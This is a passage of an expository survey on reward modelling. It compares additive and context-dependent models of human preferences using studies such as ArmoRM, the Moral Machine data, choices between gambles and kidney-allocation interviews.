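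The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so the model had the right form by design. In the tests with one context-dependent feature, the researchers also specified for the method which feature it was. The results show how much data the right structure can save, but not how well the method works when people's preferences have a different structure.

Even under these conditions, some learned features varied when the stove was off or the cup was empty, although they should have been constant. The true preference changed abruptly at those points, but the training states had random levels of heat and fullness, so almost none had the stove completely off or the cup completely empty.

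The researchers then asked 12 people to teach a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Participants answered 100 questions about each feature. They inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature on a screen, where they could change the context and see how the feature's value varied around the table. They rated how well each version matched their preferences on a scale from 4 to 28. The original feature averaged 12.3, and the versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7.

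This is evidence that people can teach such features and judge the result, though the study did not test complete rewards or a robot's behaviour. The participants' preferences also varied. Seven wanted the robot to stay farther from a hotter stove, while the other five each had their own version. One made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula, so the effect of heat depended on another part of the context. Distances are easy to draw as a map, but according to the study, features involving rotation, such as the angle of a cup, are harder to display.

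### Weights set by the prompt

For a chatbot, the context is usually the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores each reply on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, called a gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each objective counts:

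r(prompt, reply) = Σ gateₖ(prompt) × scoreₖ(prompt, reply)

The gate's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a dangerous request, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8. The answer then gets a total reward of 0.34 and the refusal 0.78. For a harmless request, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, so the answer gets 0.83 and the refusal 0.36.

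The gate can represent any interaction between the prompt and an objective except one that reverses the objective's direction, because it can give an objective zero weight but not negative weight. The form also excludes interactions between objectives. For example, the gate cannot set the weight on politeness to zero when a reply is false, because the reply is not part of its input. The scores can partly make up for both limits because the network that produces them takes the prompt and reply together as input.

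The researchers started from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, an open language model. They fitted a linear layer to predict the 19 ratings, then trained only the gate on pairs of replies. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original model and 89.3 for a model with about 40 times as many parameters. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and difficult chat questions, where it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The main results do not include a version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the additional ratings and comparisons.

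ArmoRM is fairly easy to interpret for a single prompt. A person can look at the 19 scores and weights and see, for instance, that a reply won because of its safety score. But most of the scores tended to rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. A high weight on helpfulness may therefore also penalise long replies, which the weights alone don't show.

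It is much harder to predict what weights the gate will choose for the next prompt. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with about two million connections between those layers alone. The same difficulty affects *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the internals of reward models. Many of its analyses need a single direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to higher reward, but in ArmoRM this direction changes with the prompt. The library therefore either averages the directions of the 19 objectives as an approximation or analyses each objective separately.

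### Context multiplied by response features

A simpler rule than a gate is to make each weight a weighted sum of context features. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use this form for people with different backgrounds:

r = Σᵢ Σⱼ Θᵢⱼ × contextᵢ × featureⱼ

The table Θ has one entry for each pair of a context feature and a response feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked what a star is. A scientist may want to hear about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may prefer "a giant glowing ball in the sky". If the weight on technical detail is −1 + 2 × (scientific training), it is −1 for someone with no training and +1 for someone fully trained. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, this rule can reverse a preference. It can also represent the lamp preference with a single entry, if reading and on are coded as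 +1 and sleeping and off as −1.

The form leaves out interactions between two response features and joint effects of two context features, unless the designer adds their products as features. Each weight must also change linearly with each context feature, so a taste for detail that rises until age 30 and then falls would require another feature.

With 20 context features and 29 response features, the table has 580 entries. It has 245,760 if the response features are the 12,288 units in the last layer of GPT-3. To keep the number of parameters down, Lee and colleagues require the table to have low rank, which means that it is a sum of a few products, each multiplying one weighted sum of context features by one weighted sum of response features. With rank 1, everyone judges replies by the same combination of features, and people differ only in how strongly they respond to it and in which direction.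 With rank 3, the 580-entry table has only 138 free parameters.

In simulations with tables of this size, the low-rank method chose better actions than two methods that estimated the full table. Its losses were almost zero when the true table had rank 1, and its advantage shrank as the rank rose. It also did better on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score replies from eight language models. The prompts and replies were real, but Lee and colleagues generated the users' contexts at random, constructed a low-rank table, and used it to simulate the choices. They therefore assumed low-rank preferences in both tests. Since the competing methods also used context, the tests measure the benefit of the low-rank restriction, not of including context.

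If the context and response features have clear names, a person can read Θ as a table and look up how training affects the value of technical detail. If the response features are instead the internal units of a language model, the formula is just as simple, but the entries of Θ mean little to a reader.

### Personal weights over shared features

The low-rank method needs a description of each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, need only some of the person's choices:

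r(person, prompt, reply) = Σ weightᵢ(person) × featureᵢ(prompt, reply)

A language model learns the features from many raters' choices while also fitting separate weights for each rater. This requires a record of who made each choice. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using ordinary logistic regression.

The features can combine the prompt and reply in any way, but everyone shares them, so the model can represent only personal tastes that are weighted sums of those features. Adding more features relaxes this limit, but with too many, each rater could in effect have a separate reward model, and the features would be of little use for anyone new. In the researchers' error bound, part of the error also remains if there are few raters, however many choices each one makes. The bound therefore favours spreading a fixed number of comparisons across as many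 people as possible.

To test the model, the researchers invented users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of the preferences of 500 users.

A simpler approach is to refit the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, to the same ten choices. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled choices do not capture how people differ. Letting each person's preferences depend nonlinearly on the features also worked poorly, probably because ten choices were too few to fit the extra parameters.

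The invented users had linear preferences, which again matched the form of the model. A second test replaced the users with publicly available reward models and kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. After 50 choices, the adapted model matched or outperformed the alternatives in most cases. The reward models are more realistic than the invented users, but each reflects the average preferences of many people, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for individuals.

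Barreto and colleagues argue that a weighted sum should make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, and that developers could add named features such as safety. But the learned features have no names, and their weights can be misleading. Suppose a reward is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. Replacing φ₁ with φ₁ + φ₂, and each person's w₂ with w₂ − w₁, leaves every reward unchanged. A person whose weights were 1 and 1 now has weights of 1 and 0, and appears not to care about the second feature. A low-rank table has the same ambiguity when each entry is a sum of more than one product.

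## Large sets of human choices: additive models against neural networks

Large records of human choices, unlike simulated users, can show how often real preferences do not fit an additive reward. One of the largest comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car is about to hit one of two groups and the player decides which group to spare. Players in more than 200 countries made about forty million decisions. The game uses 20 kinds of character, such as girls, old men, doctors, criminals and dogs. The pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally, or at a place without a signal.

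### Two models of the same decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. Their additive model gives each group the value

value = Σ weight(character) × number of that character − penalties

The reward includes two penalties, one if the car must swerve to save the group and one if the group is crossing illegally. It is linear, with 22 weights, and is fitted with the Bradley-Terry model.

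The neural network had over 3,000 weights and received the same information. It predicted the choice directly from both groups, so it could represent any interaction, including one where the value of one group depends on who is in the other.

The additive model correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions on dilemmas left out of training, and the network predicted 76.8%. Without the two penalties, the additive model reached only 71.9%. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 80.4% by predicting the majority choice for each dilemma. This ceiling is probably too high because they used the same answers to make and test the predictions. If only one player faced a dilemma, this method would always predict that player's choice correctly.

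### Reversed judgements behind a small gap

A difference of only 1.2 percentage points can come from a few cases in which the additive model is badly wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper by the same team, lists some of these cases. It used 12.5 million decisions and found similar accuracies of 76.3% for the additive model and 77.4% for the network.

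| Choice | People | Additive model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a pregnant woman crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Save a male doctor crossing illegally over a dog crossing legally | 69% | 31% | 71% |
| Save a boy crossing illegally over an old man crossing legally | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| Save a boy over a man, with no signal | 89% | 58% | 90% |

In the first row, the additive model predicts that most people would save the cat. It correctly predicts about 22% of the decisions, when it could have correctly predicted about 78%. If cases like this made up just 2% of the data and the two models were equally accurate on everything else, the overall accuracy gap would be 1.1 points, equal to the entire gap in the conference paper. In the last row, the additive model loses no accuracy because it picks the right side, but it greatly underestimates how strongly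 people prefer to save the boy.

The researchers looked for cases where the network did much better, so the table shows how wrong an additive model can be, but not how often. The additive model fails in the first row because the car is heading for the woman, so both penalties apply to her, and together they outweigh the difference between a woman and a cat. Larger weights on people would fix this case. But those weights also determine how strongly the model favours a group with one extra person, so increasing them would probably cause errors elsewhere.

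### Finding the missing interactions

The usual way to improve a model is to study its largest errors. With millions of different dilemmas, however, many of the largest errors come from noise in the data. If y is the observed choice rate, f the true rate and g the additive model's prediction, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise variance

The additive model's worst apparent error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, only 11% to 26% of players chose to kill the people, so the error was probably in the data for that dilemma rather than in the model.

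The researchers therefore compared the additive model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw data. The network's predictions draw on many similar dilemmas, so an odd result in one of them has little influence. This works only if there are enough data to make the network's errors smaller than the noise in the data. When the network began to outperform the additive model, the researchers took this as a sign that they had enough data.

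They then grouped the largest disagreements, named what the cases had in common, and added it to the model as a new feature. They did this four times:

1. The first round added six contrasts: people against animals, old against young, more against fewer, male against female, fit against fat, and high against low status. Accuracy rose to 76.0%.
2. The second added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and brought accuracy to 76.4%.
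3. The third combined pairs of conditions, for instance a contrast and the crossing signal. Accuracy stayed at 76.4%, although another measure of fit improved.
4. The fourth combined three conditions, such as a car heading for people who are crossing illegally when the other group consists of animals. Accuracy reached 76.8%, the same as the network.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model with the right features can be both accurate and interpretable. Their result supports this, but finding the features took a neural network, millions of choices and several rounds of human judgement. An automatic search did much worse, reaching only 75.8% accuracy. It started with the original features and their two- and three-way interactions, then removed those with no clear effect. A model has to check which of the 20 characters are present to recognise a dilemma as people against animals, so the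 researchers describe this feature as at least a twenty-way interaction. A person recognises it at once because "people" and "animals" are familiar categories. The creators of the Moral Machine had also built many dilemmas around the six contrasts, which may have made them easier to find than interactions in ordinary preferences.

The final model has 211 weights, all of them named but easy to misread. The weights are 0.339 for a man, 0.333 for a dog and 0.271 for an old man. Someone who read only these numbers would conclude that players valued dogs about as much as men. Most of the preference for people is in a separate weight of 1.034 for dilemmas that set people against animals.

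Some of the new features also describe the comparison between the two groups rather than either group alone. "Old against young" applies only when the groups differ in age, so its value for a group of pedestrians depends on who is in the other group. The final model can predict which of two outcomes people will choose, but it is not a reward model in the usual sense, because it doesn't score each outcome separately.

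Although their average accuracy is equal, the two models do not agree on every case. In the dilemma with the largest disagreement listed for the fourth round, they still predicted opposite majorities. The network predicted that 28% of players would choose to kill one group and the readable model predicted 56%, while the actual share was 27%.

### Small samples

With few decisions, the additive model predicted better than the network. Its accuracy changed little as the data grew, while the network kept improving. In the conference paper, the network predicted better only from around 100,000 decisions, far more than a typical laboratory study collects. A few hundred answers can determine the additive model's 22 weights fairly well, but they leave the network with a large estimation error.

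Adding the six contrasts as inputs to the network improved its predictions on small samples but made almost no difference on large ones. The network could apparently learn the contrasts itself, given enough data. A designer with a few thousand comparisons may therefore gain more from a well-chosen feature than from a larger hypothesis class.

### Three experiments on the interactions

Patterns found by searching a large dataset may be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

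The model had needed a rule favouring people over animals, but with that rule it overestimated how often players would save a criminal. In the first experiment, participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. This confirms that people treat criminals differently, but an additive reward with a low weight for criminals would predict the same result. The evidence for an interaction comes from the original data, where a low weight was not enough to explain players' choices.

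The second tested whether people hold children less responsible for crossing illegally. Participants chose between a child and an old adult, and between the same two people with another adult added to each side. Under an additive reward, the extra adults cancel out, so the percentages should not change. In the Moral Machine data, 66% of players saved a girl crossing illegally in the car's path rather than an old woman. With a woman added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. When the girl's side crossed legally, the figures were 89% without the added women and 87% with them.

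The experiment found a significant difference in three of the four cases where the researchers predicted one, and no significant difference in seven of the eight where they predicted none. The differences in the first four cases were 5 to 8 points, smaller than in the original data. The direction of the effect is unclear because the text describes the same effect as in the game, but the supplementary table gives higher percentages for the child's side when the adult is present. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect was reversed. A change in either direction is evidence against an additive reward.

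The third experiment tested how people treat someone when no signal shows whether that person is crossing legally. Participants chose between a man and a woman, or between an athlete and a large person. Without a signal, the share who saved women and athletes in the car's path was about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. For men and large people, it was below the halfway point. For example, 14% saved an adult man when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal cases. All eight predictions held. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already want to save.

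This comparison alone doesn't rule out an additive reward. An additive reward puts the case without a signal halfway between the legal and illegal crossings in reward, but not necessarily in percentages. Suppose the reward difference for saving the man is −1.8 without a signal, and the signal moves it by 1.7 in either direction. Then 14% would save him without a signal, 48% if he crossed legally and 3% if he crossed illegally, so the average with a signal would be 25%. With a difference of 0.2 for the woman and the same effect of the signal, 55% would save her without a signal and an average of 53% would save her with one. The experiment found 55% without a signal and an average of 50% with one. The second experiment is therefore the clearest test of the three.

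### How pooling can create an interaction

The Moral Machine analysis fits one model to everybody. Could people with different additive preferences look, when pooled, as if they had an interaction? Suppose everyone subtracts 2 points for crossing illegally. For 70% of people, a person is worth 6 points more than a cat, and for the other 30% they are worth the same. Every individual has an additive reward. The Bradley-Terry model then gives these choices:

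| Choice | First group (70%) | Second group (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a person over a cat, with no signal | 99.8% | 50% | 85% |
| Save a person crossing illegally over one crossing legally | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Save a person crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally | 98% | 12% | 72% |

To match the first two rows of the pooled data, a single additive reward must value a person 1.72 points more than a cat and set the penalty at 2. It then predicts that 43% will save the person in the last row, but 72% do. The real case of the pregnant woman and the cat is similar, with 41% predicted and 78% observed. A network trained on the pooled choices would correctly predict 72%. Nobody in this example ignores the law when an animal is on the other side, but a researcher might conclude from the network's prediction that people do. The apparent interaction comes from a hidden context,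 the identity of the person choosing.

Pooling may have produced some of the interactions in the Moral Machine data, but it cannot easily explain the second experiment. If everyone's reward were additive, adding the same adult to both sides would leave the difference in reward unchanged for each person, whatever their weights, so the pooled percentages would not change either. To find out whether pooling caused the other interactions, researchers need enough answers from each person to fit individual models.

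*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared deep networks with a hierarchical Bayesian model, the statistical method that the Moral Machine researchers had used. The networks learned a group's overall morality better than the Bayesian model did when that model's assumptions did not match the group. The study used simulated populations, so it does not show how large the mismatch is for real players.

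### Choices between gambles

Psychologists and economists have long studied a simpler kind of decision, the choice between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. Even sensible, consistent preferences between gambles involve an interaction between payoff and probability. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, so an extra ten dollars is worth much more at a 90% probability than at 1%. A weighted sum of payoffs and probabilities cannot represent this interaction.

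For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles. They predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble. Linear regression on the raw payoffs and probabilities was typically off by 20 percentage points, and the best neural network by just under 10. Giving the linear model expected value as a feature would probably remove much of this difference.

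On a smaller dataset with 90 training problems, an ordinary network had a typical error of 27 points, compared with 10 for a psychological theory called BEAST. BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's expected value with a few imagined outcomes, partly to avoid regret. Bourgin and colleagues then trained a network on BEAST's answers to about 100,000 problems before adjusting it to the human choices, which reduced the error to 7 points. With all of choices13k available, training on BEAST's answers first gave almost no benefit.

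Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) fitted increasingly flexible classes of models to people's choices between two gambles on 9,831 problems, to find out which restrictions reduce accuracy (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*). The accuracies below are the share of problems for which a model correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

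| What the model can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A learned curve for payoffs, multiplied by the stated probabilities | 81.41% |
| Learned curves for both payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Any function of both gambles together | 84.81% |

The second row corresponds to prospect theory, in which people weigh payoffs and probabilities subjectively. Peterson and colleagues also tested a model that falls between the second and third rows. It was a neural network that could give each gamble any value, as long as the value depended only on that gamble, which makes it an unrestricted reward model. It predicted choices better than prospect theory, but the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. A reward model that scores each option separately cannot represent this kind of context dependence, even with unlimited size and data.

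In further tests, letting the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only a little. Including the payoffs of the competing gamble helped much more, and adding information about probabilities helped slightly further.

Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model that reached 84.15%. It has two curves for payoffs, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two for probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the mix of curves. If one gamble is worse in every respect, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it. A person can read the curves, but the rule for mixing them is harder to follow, as with ArmoRM's gate. The model needed less data than the unrestricted network.

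Pooling could produce some of this context dependence too. As a partial check, the researchers adjusted the mixed model to each participant and tested it on that person's other choices. Its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory, so it kept a modest advantage at the level of individuals.

The pattern also appears in strategic games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied over 90,000 decisions in two-player games. A neural network again predicted choices better than the leading theories did, and the researchers modified it to make it interpretable.

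### Later analyses of the gamble data

A network can also learn features of a dataset that have little to do with preference. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained a network on laboratory choices and tested it on choices13k, whose participants worked online. Its typical error was 7 points on new laboratory problems and 17 on the online ones. Networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory data.

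Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. In nearly all such problems, 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose the dominating gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected that many online participants were guessing or answering carelessly, so they adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that 27.6% of online participants chose at random and the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory. Under these assumptions, if 95% of laboratory participants would choose an option, only 76% of online participants would. The adjustment reduced the error on the online problems from 17 points to 12 and closed more than half of the gap between the datasets.

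The fixed prediction for dominated gambles in the model by Peterson and colleagues may therefore describe inattention rather than a preference. The reanalysis shows that a more flexible model can be more accurate partly because it has learned how careless the participants were. It does not show that the other context effects are noise.

Other work questions whether large networks are necessary. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The winner was a large set of decision trees whose inputs were BEAST's predictions and features based on its assumptions. In a later study with nearly the same title, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that this combination of BEAST and decision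 trees also predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data and generalised well to new experiments.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automated search to find short formulas for the choices in choices13k. One of them, a version of prospect theory, reached 82.4%, about the same as the neural version with learned curves, so replacing those curves with a formula did not hurt performance. The unrestricted network reached 84.81%, and the gap probably comes from the form of prospect theory, though the two studies used slightly different sets of problems.

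Human choices can also appear complex because people differ in their reference point, the line they draw between gains and losses. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) analysed risky choices person by person. In one dataset, a model with a separate reference point for each person accounted for much of what a larger collection of decision rules had captured.

### Choices that people may not endorse

These studies all judge a model by how well it predicts choices, but people may not want a system trained on a reward model to reproduce everything they do. Bourgin and colleagues say that researchers should not judge models of behaviour by predictive accuracy alone. Peterson and colleagues call their model descriptive and say that turning it into a theory of how people should choose would take further human work.

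A network may accurately predict that a quarter of people will choose a dominated gamble over a better one, but hardly anyone would want a financial assistant to make that choice for them a quarter of the time. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments to simulate human behaviour. A perfect simulator of this kind would also reproduce people's mistakes.

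The final readable model of the Moral Machine choices gives negative weights to homeless people compared with others, to men compared with women, and to large people compared with athletes. These weights help predict what players did in a game, but the choices do not show whether players would want the same weights in a real car's software.

The interactions vary in the same way. Excusing a child who crosses illegally resembles a legal principle, since children may not understand that they are doing wrong. Giving the benefit of the doubt only to people one already wants to save looks more like motivated reasoning, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. An additive reward leaves out both, along with the rule that people come before animals even when the people are crossing illegally, which many players would probably defend. Restricting the hypothesis class removes interactions because of their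 mathematical form, so it cannot separate the ones people endorse from the ones they would disown. To do that, a designer has to ask people about the rules themselves.

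## Kidney allocation choices and the rules people say they use

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, asked people about their rules for deciding who should get a kidney when there are too few for everyone. They interviewed 20 members of the American public online in 2024. Participants imagined they had joined a hospital committee writing the allocation rules. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasoning.

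Each patient had six features: expected years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. In the first pair, the patients differed only on two features that the participant had called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for every participant, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Patient A got 14 of the 20 votes in one of these pairs and 12 in the other.

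### What people said they did

Half of the participants described thresholds or other nonlinear treatments of a feature. Three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four counted time on the waiting list only between five and ten years, because the interviewer had told them this is the average life expectancy on dialysis. An additive reward can represent both rules, but a linear one cannot.

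When the choice was hard, eight participants decided based on one prominent feature, and four counted points for each patient. One of these four gave the first patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the second patient two, for working hours and waiting time.

Some rules involved interactions between features. Two participants said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is. Another said that waiting time carried more weight in one pair because the patients were alike in other ways. This suggests context dependence, but fixed weights could also explain it, because when the other features nearly cancel out, waiting time determines the choice even if its weight has not changed.

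One participant's rule falls outside every class of reward model that scores patients separately. This person compared years of life first, and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 1 |

A beats B and B beats C on dependents, but C beats A because a difference of eight years does not count as close, so the preferences form a cycle.

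During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Keswani and colleagues also offered participants five descriptions of how people decide. Most felt closest to "give each feature a weight and add them up", but they could say only which weights were larger, not their values. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

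Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in these decisions, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One objected that AI systems "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently. Others hoped an AI system would be more objective than they were. They suspected, for example, that they valued dependents highly because they were parents.

### A hypothesis class made of editing rules

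Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a hypothesis class from rules like these. An editing rule turns each feature into a score. It may ignore the feature, apply a threshold, or give less credit for each additional unit. The rule for one feature may also depend on the value of another. The model then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals.

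Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice probabilities. Three of them apply with or without interactions:

- The order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, and they do so without sudden jumps.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other patient whom the first would beat with that probability.

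Together, these axioms imply that every patient has a single score and that the choice depends on the difference between scores. The last axiom is an idealisation, since one of the datasets below has only 81 possible patients. To get the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, Cousins and colleagues add the condition that bringing more patients into the choice must not change the ratio between any two patients' chances of being chosen.

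The version without interactions needs one more axiom. If two patients each differ from an original patient in one feature, and that feature is different for each, the probabilities of choosing the original over each of them must determine the probability of choosing it over a patient with both changes. This makes the reward additive, as in the older representation theorems.

The version with interactions applies that axiom only to changes in features that are not condition features. This produces a tree that tests the condition features and has an additive reward at each leaf instead of a single value. For example, if the condition feature is the number of dependents, years of life can count for a lot among patients with no dependents and for nothing among the others. Cousins and colleagues present their axioms as weaker than the classical ones and as allowing shortcuts, but the rule about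 close differences still does not fit them because it allows preferences to form cycles.

### Accuracy on individual people

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected the human data for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to judge 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Cousins and colleagues used answers from 15 people in a study with four features (about 383 each) and 40 people in a study with five features (about 330 each). They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules from the interviews and made 1,000 choices each.

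They fitted a separate model to each decision-maker, training on 70% of the answers and testing on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The editing-rule model could use one condition feature for each real person and none for the simulated ones. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
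|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules, trained on probabilities | 90 (6) | 90 (5) | 89 (10) |
| Editing rules, trained on classification | 90 (6) | 89 (6) | 89 (8) |
| Logistic regression (linear reward) | 90 (6) | 89 (5) | 85 (7) |
| Additive model with spline curves | 87 (9) | 84 (11) | 88 (8) |
| Decision tree | 83 (6) | 79 (6) | 82 (11) |
| Random forest | 86 (5) | 85 (4) | 87 (8) |
| Neural network classifier | 89 (5) | 86 (6) | 87 (8) |
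| Bradley-Terry with a neural network reward | 90 (6) | 78 (6) | 77 (6) |

In predicting real people's choices, the linear reward came within a percentage point of the editing rules' accuracy. Most of the more flexible models did worse, probably because they had only 230 to 270 training answers per person. The neural network reward did especially badly on the 40 people, but this may be partly because of how the researchers trained it, since the other neural network reached 86% on the same choices.

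The editing rules beat the linear reward by four points on the simulated decision-makers, which used thresholds and diminishing returns. Conditional rules did not contribute to this gain because the researchers had switched them off. The editing rules predicted better than both the linear reward and the neural network classifier for four of the five simulated decision-makers. The exception chose whichever patient more features favoured, regardless of the size of each difference. This rule can produce cycles. Suppose patients A, B and C have 1, 2 and 3 dependents, would gain 30, 10 and 20 years, and have waited 2, 3 and 1 years. B beats A on two of the three features, C beats B, and A beats C. The simulated rule therefore lies outside the hypothesis class, which may explain why the editing rules did not predict best in this case.

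Cousins and colleagues did not run their model on the human data with the conditional rules removed, so they did not directly test whether those rules improved the fit for real people. The comparison with the linear reward suggests that any gain was small, since one percentage point is about one answer in a test set of 100.

Cousins and colleagues' most detailed example is a participant for whom the editing rules were right 78% of the time, the linear reward 76% and a decision tree 70%, with standard deviations of three to five points. According to the fitted rules, this person cared about years of life only when a patient had no dependents, and the step from no dependents to one mattered far more than the step from one to two. The linear reward could express neither pattern, while the tree found both but predicted less accurately. For this participant, the conditional rule changed the explanation,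 but the evidence that it improved the predictions is weak. The explanation also needs checking, which Cousins and colleagues say user studies should do.

### Why a weighted sum is hard to beat

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews evidence that weighted sums predict numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, better than expert intuition does. Even "improper" linear models, whose weights nobody had optimised, beat expert intuition, and equal weights worked well. One of the paper's examples, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), is a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they fight. The rule was right for 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones.

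Equal weights don't need to be estimated, so small samples do no harm. Dawes was predicting outcomes, not people's choices, but the kidney data also suit weighted sums. Cousins and colleagues assumed that each feature always counts in the same direction. For instance, gaining more years of life never counts against a patient if nothing else about them changes. This excludes reversals like the lamp preference, which are the hardest kind of interaction for a linear reward.

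A linear reward can reproduce the choices of someone who doesn't add up features at all. Suppose a person compares patients on dependents, then on drinking, then on crimes, then on years of life, and moves to the next feature only after a tie. If each feature has three levels, as in the smaller study, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level produce the same choices. A lead of one level in dependents is worth 27 points, and the other features together can contribute at most 18 + 6 + 2 = 26 points in the other direction. No number of comparisons between such patients could show which method the person used.

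Other rules lead to different choices from a weighted sum in only a few pairs. Someone who treats one dependent and two dependents alike reveals this only when one patient has one and the other has two. That happens in two of every nine random pairs, and even then the other features often decide the choice. A designer could ask more questions of this kind, but which questions look most informative depends on the model the designer already assumes. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends checking the modelling assumptions carefully before choosing questions adaptively.

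Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always applied the same strict order of features without error, and fitted a separate linear model to each session of up to 60 answers. With five features, models from different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on only 89% of all possible pairs. For real people the figure was 83%, so small samples alone could account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement.

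People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. In the study with five features, participants saw six pairs repeatedly and gave their usual answer over 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three difficult ones. An average accuracy of 90% over a mixture of pairs may therefore be close to the maximum possible, which would leave little room for a better hypothesis class to improve it.

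### Whether people know how they decide

If choices cannot identify the rule, a designer might rely on what people say about it. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such reports are. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or films with nine attributes each, then reported how much each attribute had mattered and what method they had used. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to their choices.

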